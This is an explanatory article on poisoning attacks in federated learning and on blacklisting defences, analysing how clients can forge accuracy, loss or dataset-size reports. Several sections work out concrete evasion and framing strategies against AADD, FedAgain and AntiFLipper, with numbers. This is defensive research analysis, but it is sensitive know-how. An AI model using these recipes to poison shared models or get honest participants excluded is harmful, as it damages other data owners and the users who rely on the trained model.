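# Blacklisting poisoned clients in federated learning when they can forge their accuracy reports

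## Federated learning, poisoning and the blacklisting of clients

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay with their owners. The participants, called clients, may be phones, hospitals or banks. Each client trains the model on its own private data and sends back only the resulting change in the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. A central server combines these changes, called updates, into a new shared version, the global model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google introduced the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). They designed it for mobile phones, where the text and photos people produce are valuable for training but often too private to upload. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) lists later uses, including Google's Gboard keyboard, Apple's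 Siri and WeBank's credit-risk models.

The same privacy also protects attackers, because the server cannot inspect a client's data or check how the client trained. A malicious client can therefore poison the global model by sending an update that makes it worse or makes it err on inputs the attacker chooses. One remedy is to identify the client responsible and blacklist it, excluding it from all later rounds of training. Accuracy is a natural clue, because something has probably gone wrong with a client whose model classifies far fewer examples correctly than the others do. How reliable this clue is depends on where the accuracy figure comes from.

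### One round of training

At the start of round $t$ the server picks a random subset of the clients and sends them the current parameters $w_t$. Each chosen client $k$ runs stochastic gradient descent, a procedure that lowers the model's error by many small adjustments, over its own $n_k$ examples, and ends with parameters $w_{t+1}^k$. Its update is the difference $\Delta_k = w_{t+1}^k - w_t$. The server then averages the updates, giving more weight to clients with more data:

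$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\,\Delta_k$$

Here $n$ is the total number of examples that the round's clients hold. McMahan and colleagues call the procedure Federated Averaging and write it as an average of the clients' models, which is equivalent because the weights add up to one.

Suppose a model has a single parameter, currently 2.0, and three clients, A, B and C, with 100 examples each. If all are honest and send updates of +0.4, +0.6 and +0.5, the average is +0.5 and the parameter becomes 2.5. If C sends −4.0 instead, the average is (0.4 + 0.6 − 4.0)/3 = −1.0 and the parameter drops to 1.0, even though A and B both pushed it up. C can bring the average to any value $a$ by sending $3a - 1.0$, provided it can guess what A and B will send. A real model has millions of parameters, and the same arithmetic applies to each.

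C can also lie about $n_k$, because the server usually learns it from the client. In *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016), for instance, each phone sends its number of examples along with its update. If C claims 800 examples instead of 100, its weight rises from one third to 0.8, the average becomes −3.1 and the parameter ends at −1.1. *A Four-Pronged Defense Against Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* (2023) lists this kind of attack, in which clients train on little data and declare a lot. A report is any number or verdict that a client sends besides its update, such as a dataset size, an accuracy, a loss or a vote. A dataset size is also a self-report, since it concerns the client's own data and nobody else can directly observe whether it is true.

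### How clients poison a model

In data poisoning, the attacker corrupts the training examples and then trains exactly as instructed. Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems*, using CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes. They simulated 50 clients, with the server picking five in each of 200 rounds, and had the malicious clients relabel all their dog pictures as cats. With 10% of clients malicious, the share of dog pictures the global model recognised fell by about 8 percentage points; with 20%, it fell by 25. At 40%, the model recognised no dogs at all, but its accuracy over all ten classes fell only from 78.3% to 74.4%.

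Model poisoning, the stronger of the two methods, alters the update directly, as C did with its −4.0. In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018), Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues attacked a word predictor that had 80,000 participants, to make it complete certain sentences with a word of the attacker's choice. Their attack needed eight compromised participants to succeed half the time, whereas data poisoning needed 400. The survey *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) points out that data poisoning is strictly a special case of model poisoning, because corrupted data reach the server as an altered update.

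A backdoor makes a model err on inputs the attacker chooses while keeping its ordinary accuracy on others. An attacker can plant one by poisoning either the training data or the model update. In one example from Bagdasaryan and colleagues, the model classifies every car with a racing stripe as a bird. In their experiments, a single attacker picked for a single round could bring the global model to 100% accuracy on the backdoor task. They also showed how to build evasion into the attack by adding a penalty to the attacker's training objective for whatever the server's anomaly detector would notice. Backdoors are a problem for any defence based on accuracy. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* warns that a backdoor may not show up in either the global training accuracy or the accuracy of each client, and this holds even when every figure is true.

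The lazy client is a mild case. It sends back the parameters it received without training, so its update is zero. If C did this in the example above, the average would be +0.33 instead of +0.5, and the model would still improve, but more slowly. Valadi, Englund and colleagues (2022) count laziness as model poisoning in *Detection and Prevention Against Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning*. In their simulation with ten clients, two lazy ones lowered the final model's accuracy by 1.01 percentage points from a baseline of 80.4%. They suggest a commercial motive, in which the owner keeps its data out of the common pool and later uses them to improve the finished model for itself alone.

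Other authors study free-riders, clients that often have no useful data. *Rethinking the Defense Against Free-rider Attack* (2022) gives the example of a participant in a shared loan-evaluation model that contributes nothing and receives a model built on its competitors' records. The crudest free-rider returns the server's parameters unchanged, which the server could detect by comparing them with the ones it sent. *Free-rider Attacks on Model Aggregation in Federated Learning* (2020) therefore also describes a disguised version, in which the free-rider adds a little random noise. *A Survey on Federated Learning Poisoning Attacks and Defenses* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports that free-riders slow the model's convergence considerably but do not seriously harm the usefulness of the final model.

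### Assumptions about the attacker

Researchers who want a guarantee against label flippers, lazy clients and phones with faulty memory chips all at once usually assume that clients may be Byzantine. A Byzantine client, a term from distributed computing, may send anything and may collude with others, so the other kinds are milder special cases. The attacker must still be limited in some way, usually by the number of malicious clients. *FedNIA* (2025), a defence against data poisoning, makes the common assumption that fewer than half of the clients are malicious.

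Shejwalkar and colleagues think that such figures are far too pessimistic for large deployments. Gboard has roughly a billion installations, so an attacker with 25% of the clients, a share that published attacks assume, would control 250 million phones. With shares they consider realistic, they found plain averaging to be "highly robust". That seems generous given some of their own results. When one client in ten thousand poisoned its updates, accuracy on a handwriting task (FEMNIST) fell from 83.4% to 73.4%. Their case is stronger when the server adds even a simple defence, since attacks by 1% of clients then reduced accuracy by less than one point in most settings. However, they studied only attacks on general accuracy, not backdoors.

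In a small system, one or two malicious clients can do serious damage. In an experiment on handwritten digits with ten honest clients, *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (2018) reports that one malicious client lowered accuracy on the digit 1 from 96.5% to 60.7%, and two lowered it to zero. The two were sybils, meaning that one attacker controlled both. Such collusion also helps attackers hide, because several very similar poisoned updates can look like a consensus. However, *XFED* (2026) presents a model-poisoning attack that works without collusion.

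The server sends the global model to every participant, so most researchers assume the attacker knows its parameters. Under stronger assumptions, the attacker also sees the honest clients' updates and can match their typical size and spread. Tolpegin and colleagues assume a much weaker attacker, who can change the labels on one device and knows nothing about the model. Like most researchers who propose defences, they assume the server is honest.

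### Why the culprit is hard to identify

Honest clients differ from each other, often greatly. If the training examples were assigned to clients at random, each client's average error would, in expectation, equal the error on the whole collection. But in federated learning each client has its own data, such as what a phone's owner typed, and McMahan and colleagues allow for one client's data being arbitrarily unrepresentative of the whole. Such data are called heterogeneous, or non-IID (not independent and identically distributed).

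*From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (Nguyen, Bettinelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a common way to imitate differences between clients' data in experiments, which is to give each client only two of the ten handwritten digits. An honest client will then push the model towards its own two digits and away from the other eight, and its model will score badly on a test set with all ten. Bagdasaryan and colleagues observe that honest local models tend to overfit their small datasets, drift away from the global model and show low accuracy. Honest updates also vary so widely that poisoned ones are harder to detect, a problem that *GShield* (Sameera K. M., Nicolazzo and colleagues, 2025) tries to solve. A low accuracy or an unusual update may therefore come from an attacker or from an honest client with unusual data.

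The other obstacle is deliberate. Updates can leak private data (an update to a keyboard model may reveal which words a person typed), so some systems use secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that shows the server only the combined update. In the version of Bonawitz and colleagues, every pair of clients agrees on a random mask, which one of them adds to its update and the other subtracts. Suppose that A adds 6 and B subtracts 6, that C adds 9 and A subtracts 9, and that B adds 3 and C subtracts 3. With the updates from before, the server receives:

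- from A: 0.4 + 6 − 9 = −2.6
- from B: 0.6 − 6 + 3 = −2.4
- from C: −4.0 + 9 − 3 = 2.0

The masks cancel in the sum, which is −3.0, the same as the sum of the raw updates. The full protocol uses whole numbers that wrap around at a fixed limit, so each masked value looks completely random. Clients also give one another shares of the secrets behind their masks. If a phone loses its connection, the server can use these shares to work out and remove the masks left over. Each client also adds a second mask of its own, which keeps its update hidden even if the server has reconstructed the masks that client shares with others.

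The server can tell from the −3.0 that the round went badly, but not that C was to blame, and nothing about C's 2.0 reveals this. The server also needs only the sum of the dataset sizes, so an inflated size would be just as hard to trace. Bonawitz and colleagues designed the protocol to protect against a curious server and assumed that all users follow it honestly, which is the reverse of the usual assumption in the poisoning literature.

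### Down-weighting, filtering and blacklisting

If the server does see individual updates and suspects C, the mildest response is to reduce C's weight. Norm-bounding, one of the simple defences that Shejwalkar and colleagues recommend, shrinks every update longer than a fixed limit to that limit. With a limit of 1, C's −4.0 becomes −1.0 and the average is zero. C has cancelled the round's progress but has not reversed it. *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* instead reduces the influence of clients whose contributions are suspiciously alike.

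Filtering leaves C's update out of the current round, so the server averages only A and B and gets +0.5. In *Secure Federated Learning Against Model Poisoning Attacks via Client Filtering*, Yaldiz, Zhang and Avestimehr (2023) compare the last layer of each update with the last layer of the global model and drop the clients whose similarity score is much higher than the rest. Their server keeps no record of past rounds, so it treats a client dropped in one round like any other client in the next.

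Blacklisting makes the exclusion permanent. Valadi and colleagues used it against lazy clients. Their server permanently disconnects any client that it has flagged three times in the last ten rounds, so it does not have to catch a persistent attacker again every round. But if the server blacklists an honest client by mistake, the global model permanently loses data that perhaps no other client has. Requiring three flags reduces the risk of blacklisting an honest client by chance, but it does not solve the problem of heterogeneous data, because an honest client with unusual data is likely to look unusual in every round.

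Blacklisting also requires clients to return under the same identity. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* notes that a server picking a few thousand phones per round from hundreds of millions will hardly ever meet the same one twice, so a rule that blacklists clients after three flags in ten rounds would almost never apply. An attacker who can register new clients at will can also return under a new identity. Blacklisting is therefore best suited to a consortium of up to a hundred hospitals or banks that take part in most rounds. Shejwalkar and colleagues doubt that model poisoning is a major risk there, since contracts bind the members and professionals maintain their software. This argument is persuasive about hackers, but less so about a member that wants the shared model without sharing its data.

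The server needs evidence about each client. It can measure accuracy itself by running a client's model on its own labelled examples, but this requires having such examples and seeing the individual model, which secure aggregation prevents. It can ask clients to vote on the shared model. Or it can ask each client how accurate its own model is, which takes little effort and discloses very little but relies entirely on the client's honesty. If C is willing to send −4.0 instead of an honest +0.5, it can just as easily claim an accuracy of 90%. The central question is whether blacklisting still works when the suspected client supplies the evidence.

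## What an accuracy report measures and who can falsify it

Accuracy is the share of test examples that a model classifies correctly. For a model with parameters $w$ and $m$ test examples, each an input $x_i$ with its correct label $y_i$, it is

$$A = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}\left[f(x_i; w) = y_i\right]$$

where $f(x_i; w)$ is the model's answer and the bracket counts 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The result depends on the model and on the examples, and whoever does the counting can write down a different number. To judge an accuracy figure, a server therefore needs to know who ran the test, which model they tested and on whose data. Four combinations are common in federated learning:

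| Who runs the test | Model tested | Data | Who could falsify the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server | A client's model | The server's trusted dataset | Only the server |
| Client | Its own model | Its own | That client |
| Client | The global model | Its own | That client |
| Client | Another client's model | Its own | The client running the test |

Even an honestly reported accuracy is only an estimate. If a model's true accuracy is 80%, its score on 100 random examples has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2/100}$, or 4 percentage points. On 25 examples it is 8 points, so an honest client with little test data could easily report about 70% or 90%.

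### The server tests a client's model

In this arrangement the server uses its own trusted, labelled data, which the attacker cannot touch, to test the model that a client returns. The client sends no accuracy figure, so it cannot forge one. In *Challenges and Approaches for Mitigating Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning*, Shi, Wan and colleagues (2021) call such defences performance-based. They consider these defences much more reliable than those that only compare updates with each other, but less practical because they need clean data. One example is Zeno, which scores each update by its size and by how much it would lower the model's error on a small validation set.

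A model with a backdoor can still pass, because the trusted dataset is unlikely to contain the inputs that trigger the backdoor. The test can also be unfair to honest clients with unusual data. If a client has images of only two of the ten handwritten digits and its model always answers with one of those two, the model cannot score above 20% on a test set with equal numbers of all ten.

### A client reports on its own model

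If the server has no labelled data, it can ask each client to test its own newly trained model and report the accuracy. This is purely a self-report, so a client can inflate it to avoid being blacklisted for low accuracy, or to gain influence if the server gives more weight to accurate clients.

Jamshidi, Abdul-Wahab and colleagues (2026), in *Tri-LLM Cooperative Federated Zero-Shot Intrusion Detection with Semantic Disagreement and Trust-Aware Aggregation*, propose a system of the latter kind for detecting attacks on networks of connected devices. Three large language models turn written descriptions of each type of attack into vectors (lists of numbers), and the average of the three serves as a prototype of that attack. Each client then trains a small model that maps its own network traffic onto the right prototypes. Its loss $L_i$, a measure of error for which lower is better, is the average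 squared distance by which it misses them on its own data. The client sends the server its parameters and this loss, and the server computes a trust score:

$$\tau_i = \frac{1}{L_i + \epsilon}$$

The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. The server combines each new score with the client's earlier ones so that trust changes gradually. It then averages the clients' models, weighting each in proportion to its client's combined score.

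Suppose nine of ten clients honestly report a loss of 0.5, and $\epsilon$ is 0.001. Each honest client has a trust score of about 2. If the tenth client reports a loss of 0.05, its score is 19.6, and its share of the weight approaches 52% instead of the 10% it would have had with the same loss as the others. If it reports a loss of zero, its share approaches 98%. The blending only delays this, because a client that repeats the same false report every round will eventually have the trust score computed from that report.

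In their security analysis, Jamshidi and colleagues argue that the weighting limits the harm from poisoned updates unless a majority of clients are compromised, since poisoned models have higher losses. But clients report their own losses, and in the example above one liar in ten received most of the weight. Later in the paper, they acknowledge that the mechanism relies on honest reporting and offers no full guarantee against Byzantine clients. In their experiment on trust, they track the entropy of the weights, which is highest when all clients count equally. It fell by about 0.00024 over six rounds. If the weights started out equal, as their algorithm specifies, they ended up differing from equal shares by only about 2%. This shows that the weighting is stable, but not that it can suppress a bad client, let alone one that lies about its loss.

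A self-report can also mislead when it is true. A client might relabel its dog pictures as cats, as in the experiments of Tolpegin and colleagues, and then train and test its model on the relabelled pictures. The better the model learns to call dogs cats, the higher its accuracy on that data, so the client can honestly report a high figure and look like a good participant. Jamshidi and colleagues' loss has the same weakness, because the client computes it on its training data.

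### A client reports on the global model

The server can instead ask every client to test the same global model. *FedAgain* (Reyes-Amezcua, Lopez-Tiro and colleagues, 2026) uses this test to decide how far to trust each hospital in a federation that learns to identify kidney stones from endoscope images. Before training, each client runs the global model on its own validation images and reports the average loss, $E_k$. For classification this is usually the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct label. The loss is 0.11 if that probability is 0.9 and 0.69 if it is 0.5, though both answers may count as correct. Earlier versions of FedAgain used accuracy, and the researchers switched to loss because it also reflects how confident the model is, but a reported loss is no easier for the server to verify.

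The other ingredient is the distance $D_k$ between the parameters the client returns and the ones it received. The client's trust score is

$$T_k = \frac{1}{E_k D_k + \varepsilon}$$

with $\varepsilon = 0.001$, and the server weights each client's model by its share of the total trust. In the paper's own example, one client has a loss of 0.25 and a distance of 0.8, and another has a loss of 0.5 and a distance of 0.6. The products are 0.2 and 0.3, so the client with the lower loss counts about 1.5 times as much. If these are the only two clients, the other has 40% of the weight. By reporting a loss of 0.05 instead of 0.5, it can raise its share to 87%.

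The paper is inconsistent about who computes the distance $D_k$. In the main text, the client sends both numbers, but in the step-by-step algorithm, the server calculates $D_k$. The server should calculate it, because it already holds both sets of parameters and a client that reports the distance could falsify it as well as the accuracy.

However, checking the distance does not help much. A client's pull on the global model is its weight multiplied by the distance it moved, and as long as $\varepsilon$ is small compared with $E_k D_k$, the distance cancels:

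$$\frac{T_k}{\sum_j T_j}\, D_k \;\approx\; \frac{1}{E_k}\cdot\frac{1}{\sum_j T_j}$$

The server can measure the length of an update, and an attacker who sends a longer one loses weight in proportion. But the server can't check the reported loss, and an attacker who halves it roughly doubles its influence, as long as the other clients still hold most of the trust.

The formula also gives too much weight to lazy clients, even when they report honestly. A client that returns the global model unchanged has a distance of zero, so its trust score is 1/0.001 = 1,000 whatever its loss. Alongside nine working clients with scores of about 5, it would receive 96% of the weight, and the global model would hardly change.

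Reyes-Amezcua and colleagues tested FedAgain with ten clients on seven sets of kidney-stone images, corrupting images and updates but not the reported losses. With 40% of clients corrupted, FedAgain's average accuracy was 72.9%, against 68.1% for plain averaging. Taking the median of the clients' values for each parameter is simpler, needs no reports, and did better, at 75.1%. The median as the researchers define it does not use the number of Byzantine clients, although they object that it requires knowing that number in advance. Their results support FedAgain as a way of coping with poor images, but provide no evidence that it can cope with false reports.

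Every client tests the same global model before its own training, so honest reports differ because the clients' data differ, and they contain no information about the updates that follow. An attacker with clean validation images can truthfully report a low loss and then send a poisoned update. A hospital that treats rare types of stone may truthfully report a high loss, and the server will reduce the hospital's weight even though its images may be the ones the global model needs most.

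Reports on the global model are more informative when the server uses them to judge the model itself, for example to decide whether to keep the latest version. A client that tests a model on its own data for the server is called a validator. A dishonest validator can report a high accuracy for a poisoned model so that the server keeps it, or a low accuracy for a clean one so that the server discards a good round of training. If nine validators report 80% and one reports zero, the average is 72%, which might be low enough to raise an alarm, but the median is still 80%. The server can therefore limit the effect of one false report by choosing how to combine the reports, which it can't do when each client's accuracy is reported only by that client.

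### Clients test one another's models

Validators can also test individual clients' models. The server sends client C's model to validators A and B, who run it on their own data and report the results. C can no longer write its own score, but a malicious validator can give a good score to an accomplice's poisoned model or a bad one to an honest client's model.

Under blacklisting, lying to discredit other clients may be more dangerous than lying to inflate one's own score. Inflation keeps a malicious client in the system, but discrediting removes honest clients, which increases the attackers' share of those who remain. If three of ten clients are malicious, getting two honest clients blacklisted raises the attackers' share from 30% to 37.5%, and getting four blacklisted raises it to 50%. A defence that assumes fewer than half of the clients are malicious would then no longer apply, even though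 the attackers have added no clients. Competitors also have a commercial motive to discredit each other, since a bank, for example, may like to see a rival lose access to a shared model.

The server could ask several validators to test each model, but even honest validators will disagree. Suppose one client has only the digits 0 and 1, another has only 8 and 9, and each has trained a model that recognises only its own digits. Each will truthfully report an accuracy near zero for the other's model. The server cannot tell from these two reports whether one client is attacking the other, both are lying or both are honest.

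Having clients test one another's models also reduces their privacy, because the validators see the individual models that secure aggregation is meant to hide. Clients that trust a central server with their updates may not want other clients to see them.

### False dataset sizes

A client that reports its accuracy truthfully can still gain influence by misstating how many examples it has. In 2021 Shi and colleagues called this a weight attack and described two versions. In the first, an attacker with about as much data as the other clients claims to have much more. In the second, an attacker with very little data claims to have a normal amount. They tested only the second, because a server might require proof of an unusually large claim but would have no reason to check an ordinary one.

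The experiment used CIFAR-10 and 20 clients, all of which took part in every round. Honest clients had 2,500 images each and attackers only 100, but all clients had equal weight. The attackers trained as instructed, without changing labels or altering their updates, so their models were flawed only because they had learned from so few images.

With eight attackers, the false dataset sizes gave them 40% of the weight, when their true sizes would have given them 2.6% (800 of 30,800 images). Under Multi-Krum and FABA, two defences that discard unusual updates, the false sizes lowered the global model's accuracy by about 20%. Flipping labels, or multiplying the model's parameters by −4, lowered it by only 2–5% under the same defences. With ten attackers out of 20, training under Multi-Krum and FABA failed to converge, and accuracy was about 20%. Accuracy was higher under Zeno and a defence based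 on the median, but still about 10% below the run without attackers.

These results probably exaggerate the effect of lying about dataset size. If the run without attackers had 20 honest clients with 2,500 images each, the model learned from 50,000 images in that run and only 26,000 in the run with ten attackers, so it would have lost some accuracy even if the server had known the true sizes. An ordinary median also counts every client equally, so claiming a false size gains nothing there. The experiment does show that these defences can fail against clients whose updates are merely poor.

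A client can also amplify a false accuracy by overstating how many test examples it has. Suppose a server averages the accuracies that clients report for the global model, weighted by their number of test examples. Clients A and B report 80% on 100 examples each, and C falsely reports 20%. If C also claims 100 examples, the average is 60%. If C claims 800, it is 32%. A server that guards against implausible accuracies but accepts any dataset size is therefore still easy to manipulate.

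### A true accuracy for the wrong model

Suppose that C trains a model honestly, tests it properly and finds an accuracy of 90%. It then sends the server that figure with a different, poisoned model. The 90% is a real test result, but for a model that the server never receives. This is the binding problem, in which nothing ties the reported number to the submitted parameters. In Jamshidi and colleagues' system, for example, the client sends a model and a loss together, and the server cannot check that the loss came from that model.

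A client cannot have one model tested and submit another if the server tests the exact parameters it is about to average. But if validators do the testing and the client hands out the copies, client C could give validators A and B a clean model and send the server a poisoned one. The server can prevent this by forwarding the copy it received. In FedAgain, clients test the global model that the server sent them, so it is clear which model they should have tested, though a client may not have actually run it.

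The test data must be fixed as well. If C has 1,000 examples and its model gets 600 right, its accuracy is 60%. But C can test on only those 600 and truthfully report 100%. A cryptographic proof that C calculated its accuracy correctly would not help unless it also fixed the model and examples used, and C would have to commit to the examples before it knew which ones the model gets right.

An accuracy report may not match the client's model even when nobody has cheated. The audit of the FedPARETO code that Mazumdar, Rakesh and Samanta published in August 2026 concerns such a mismatch in benchmark code, not an attack. A code review for *BackFed*, a benchmark for backdoor attacks in federated learning, found bugs of other kinds in the official code of several attacks, which made the attacks look more effective than they were. Similar bugs could occur in the software of an honest hospital or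 bank, which would then send wrong figures every round without knowing it. A server that blacklists every client whose report does not match its model would also expel this honest client.

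## Blacklisting by accuracy, and what forged reports do to it

A server that blacklists clients for low accuracy needs a rule for how low is too low. Valadi and colleagues proposed one in 2022, average accuracy deviation detection (AADD). The server averages the accuracies of all clients and flags any client whose accuracy is too far below that average. The rule is simple enough that one can work out by hand how it would treat forged figures.

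### The AADD rule

After each round, the server tests every client's newly trained model on the same labelled images. It flags client $k$ if the client's accuracy $A_k$ is below the average $\bar{A}$ by more than a margin $m$:

$$A_k < \bar{A} - m(x), \qquad m(x) = 1.6\,\frac{\sqrt[3]{3300\,\ln x}}{x^{2/3}}$$

The margin is in percentage points, and $x$ is the round number plus 2. The published plot starts at $x = 2$, so the first round apparently counts as round 0. With that numbering, the margin is 13.3 points in the first round, 10.5 in the third ($x = 4$), 5.3 in the fifteenth ($x = 16$) and 5.1 in the sixteenth, the last round in the experiments.

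The constants have no theoretical basis. Valadi and colleagues looked at how much their clients' accuracies varied in each round and fitted a curve of the same shape, so a different model or dataset would need a different curve. They name the margin as one of two weak points in the method and suggest basing it on the spread of the clients' scores and the global model's latest improvement, instead of on the round number alone.

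A client that mislabels a single class may lose little overall accuracy, so a second version of the rule, AADD 2.0, also compares the clients class by class, with a margin 4.8 times as wide (25.3 points in the fifteenth round). In a made-up example from the paper, one of five clients scores 22%, 67% and 84% on three classes. Its average is only about 4 points below that of all the clients, too small a gap to flag even with the fifteenth round's overall margin. But its score on the first class is 30 points below the mean of 52%, so the class check would flag it.

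The margin has to be wide because accuracy on a single class varies a lot from run to run. For example, the global model recognised 57.4% of one class in the baseline run and 68.4% in one of the attacked runs. The class check assumes that every client has examples of every class, and Valadi and colleagues advise leaving out any class that some clients lack.

### What AADD caught

The experiments tested the rule on CIFAR-10 with ten clients, two of them poisoned, over 16 rounds. The data were homogeneous. Each client had 5,000 images, split into two halves that it used in alternate rounds. The server made 160 decisions in each experiment, 32 about poisoned clients and 128 about honest ones.

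| What the two poisoned clients did | Version of AADD | Poisoned, flagged (of 32) | Honest, flagged (of 128) | Fall in global accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave random labels to 900 of 2,500 images | 1.0 | 16 | 3 | 1.4 |
| Relabelled one class as another | 1.0 | 14 | 1 | 0.06 |
| Gave random labels to one class | 2.0 | 22 | 3 | 2.1 |
| Altered random pixels in every image | 1.0 | 16 | 3 | 0.9 |
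| Returned the global model untrained (lazy) | 2.0 | 6 | 3 | 1.01 |

AADD caught about half of the poisoned updates in most of these tests. The class check made a large difference when the attackers gave random labels to one class, since version 1.0 flagged only 6 of 32 in that attack. Valadi and colleagues deliberately kept the attacks mild, adjusting the amount of poison to lower the global model's accuracy by about 1 to 1.5 points. Mild attacks are harder to detect than crude ones.

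In the test with random labels, 16 of the server's 19 flags were correct, but that share depends on how many clients are malicious. If only 1% of clients were malicious, and AADD caught half of the poisoned updates and wrongly flagged 3 in 128 honest ones, only about 18% of its flags would be correct. The counts are also uncertain, because they appear to come from single runs and are identical for random labels and altered pixels, which may be a coincidence or a copying error. The paper's appendix gives a second result for altered pixels, in which AADD flagged 24 poisoned updates and one honest one.

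In all of these experiments, the server measured the accuracies itself on 10,000 test images that no client controlled, so clients could not forge them. The results show that accuracy measured by the server can reveal some poisoned clients, but they do not show whether accuracy reported by clients can.

Muallem, Kausar and colleagues proposed much the same idea again in *BRFID* in September 2026, also with testing by the server. They simulated three clients that learn to recognise attacks on computer networks, and one client flipped some of its labels. On a shared test set, the accuracy of that client's model fell from 99.96% to 99.82% when it flipped 20% of its labels, to 97.65% at 40% and to 84.33% at 60%. They argue that a server with its own test data could detect the attacker when it flips at least 40% of its labels.

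They did not build such a detector, and AADD would have missed the attacker at 40%, because the attacker's accuracy was only about 1.5 points below the average of the three. The result at 60% is also odd, because if there are only two classes and most of the labels are wrong, the model would be expected to learn the wrong answers and score below 50%. These figures come from a single run, and the researchers plan to repeat the experiment. Even if the figures are accurate, they show that a client that flips a fifth of its labels looks almost exactly like an honest one.

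### The same rule with forged accuracies

Testing every model takes time and requires labelled data. Valadi and colleagues' server took three to four minutes to test ten clients' models, and many servers have no suitable test images. Suppose, then, that a server uses AADD but asks the clients to report their accuracies.

Suppose eight honest clients report 70% accuracy in the third round, and two poisoned clients have a true accuracy of 50%. If the poisoned clients report truthfully, the average is 66%, the threshold is 66 − 10.5 = 55.5%, and the server flags both. If they both claim 70%, the average is 70%, the threshold is 59.5%, and the server flags no one. They can avoid being flagged by both claiming any figure above 56.9%.

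More generally, let $p$ be the share of clients that are malicious, $a$ the accuracy of the honest clients and $c$ the accuracy that the malicious clients claim. The average is $(1-p)\,a + p\,c$. The server therefore flags

- the malicious clients if $(1-p)(a - c) > m$
- the honest clients if $p\,(c - a) > m$.

The second condition means that a malicious client can get honest clients flagged. By claiming a very high accuracy, it raises the average, and if the average rises by more than the margin, honest clients fall below the bar. In the fifteenth round the margin is only 5.3 points. If the two poisoned clients claim 97%, the average is 75.4% and the bar is 70.1%, so the server flags all eight honest clients and neither of the poisoned ones.

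| Round | Claim by the two poisoned clients | Centre used | Centre | Bar | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third | 50% (true) | Mean | 66% | 55.5% | Both poisoned clients |
| Third | 70% | Mean | 70% | 59.5% | Nobody |
| Fifteenth | 50% (true) | Mean | 66% | 60.7% | Both poisoned clients |
| Fifteenth | 97% | Mean | 75.4% | 70.1% | All eight honest clients |
| Fifteenth | 97% | Median | 70% | 64.7% | Nobody |

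Two liars out of ten can raise the average by at most a fifth of the gap between the honest accuracy and 100%, which limits this kind of framing. When the honest clients are at 70%, the liars can add 6 points, which exceeds the margin from the 12th round onwards. If they claim 100% from then on, a server that bans clients after three flags would disconnect all eight honest clients in the 14th round. If the honest clients reach 80.4%, AADD's baseline accuracy, the liars can add only 3.9 points, and the margin does not fall below that until the 27th round. Framing is therefore easiest when the task is hard and the honest scores are low.

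Getting honest clients banned is also easier when their accuracies differ. Suppose six of the eight honest clients report 71% and the other two report 67%. In the fifteenth round, false claims of 82% are enough to push those two below the threshold, and 82% is much less conspicuous than 97%. Once the server bans the two, the liars make up a quarter of the remaining clients, so their next false claims will move the average further.

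Using the median would prevent this. With eight reports of 70% and two of 97%, the median is 70% and the bar is 64.7%, so no honest client is blacklisted. As long as liars are a minority, the median stays within the range of the honest reports, although a large minority can still push it towards the top of that range and put the weakest honest clients at risk of blacklisting. But the liars still escape, because 97% is above the bar. If the server also flagged suspiciously high scores, the liars would report the typical 70%, and no way of combining the reports could detect them.

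### A blacklist based on the clients' own reports

*AntiFLipper* (Rahman, Hasan and colleagues, 2025) blacklists clients based on the accuracy they report, to protect against those that flip their labels. In every round, each client tests the global model on its own data and reports the accuracy. A client with flipped labels should report low accuracy, because the global model has learned mostly from honest clients and its predictions don't match the flipped labels. The server needs no test data and does not have to compare updates.

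The server starts with a trust of $1/N$ for each of $N$ clients. After each round, it raises the trust of clients with above-average accuracy and lowers the trust of those below average. The change is one tenth of the squared difference between the client's accuracy and the average, with accuracy measured from 0 to 1. The server then sets negative trust values to zero and rescales the total to one. From the third round on, it counts the rounds in which a client's trust is below 0.0005, and permanently excludes the client after six. It weights the remaining clients' models by their trust.

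AntiFLipper worked well when 40% of the clients swapped labels in pairs (0 with 1, 2 with 3, and so on). On the handwritten digits of MNIST, with 100 clients and homogeneous data, the global model's accuracy averaged 97.06% over the 200 rounds, compared with 51.85% for plain averaging. Several defences that inspect the updates did slightly better, at about 97.45%, but took longer. The server took 3 milliseconds per round to combine the models with AntiFLipper, and 161 milliseconds with Tolpegin and colleagues' method of detecting poisoned updates.

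All of this assumes that malicious clients report truthfully, as Rahman and colleagues state. In their threat model, the attacker can change its labels but not the testing routine or the reported accuracy. Enforcing this in practice would require protected hardware or something similar. They acknowledge that the method alone could not detect a client that falsely reports an accuracy near the average. They did not test forged reports.

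Such a forgery would be very easy. The client keeps a copy of its original labels, tests the global model on them, and reports the accuracy, which is the same figure an honest client would have reported. It then trains on the swapped labels.

Framing honest clients would also work against AntiFLipper, and much faster than against AADD. An untrained model recognises about 10% of handwritten digits. Suppose that in the first round 60 honest clients report 10% and 40 malicious ones claim 100%. The average is 46%, so each honest client is 0.36 below it and loses 0.1 × 0.36² = 0.013 in trust. Each had only 0.01, so their trust falls to zero and the malicious clients hold all the weight in the global model. If the malicious clients repeat the claim, every honest client stays below the average, and the server excludes all 60 in the eighth round. AntiFLipper's rewards for high accuracy make this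 worse, because they reward malicious clients for the same claim that harms the honest ones.

This attack falls outside Rahman and colleagues' threat model, so it does not contradict their results. But it shows that if the testing routine's protection fails, the server loses its defence and the attackers gain a way to remove all the other clients.

### Experiments with false reports

No published experiment appears to have clients forge their own accuracies to defeat a blacklist. The forged cases above for AADD and AntiFLipper are calculations from the published rules. The closest related work is on systems that weight clients instead of banning them.

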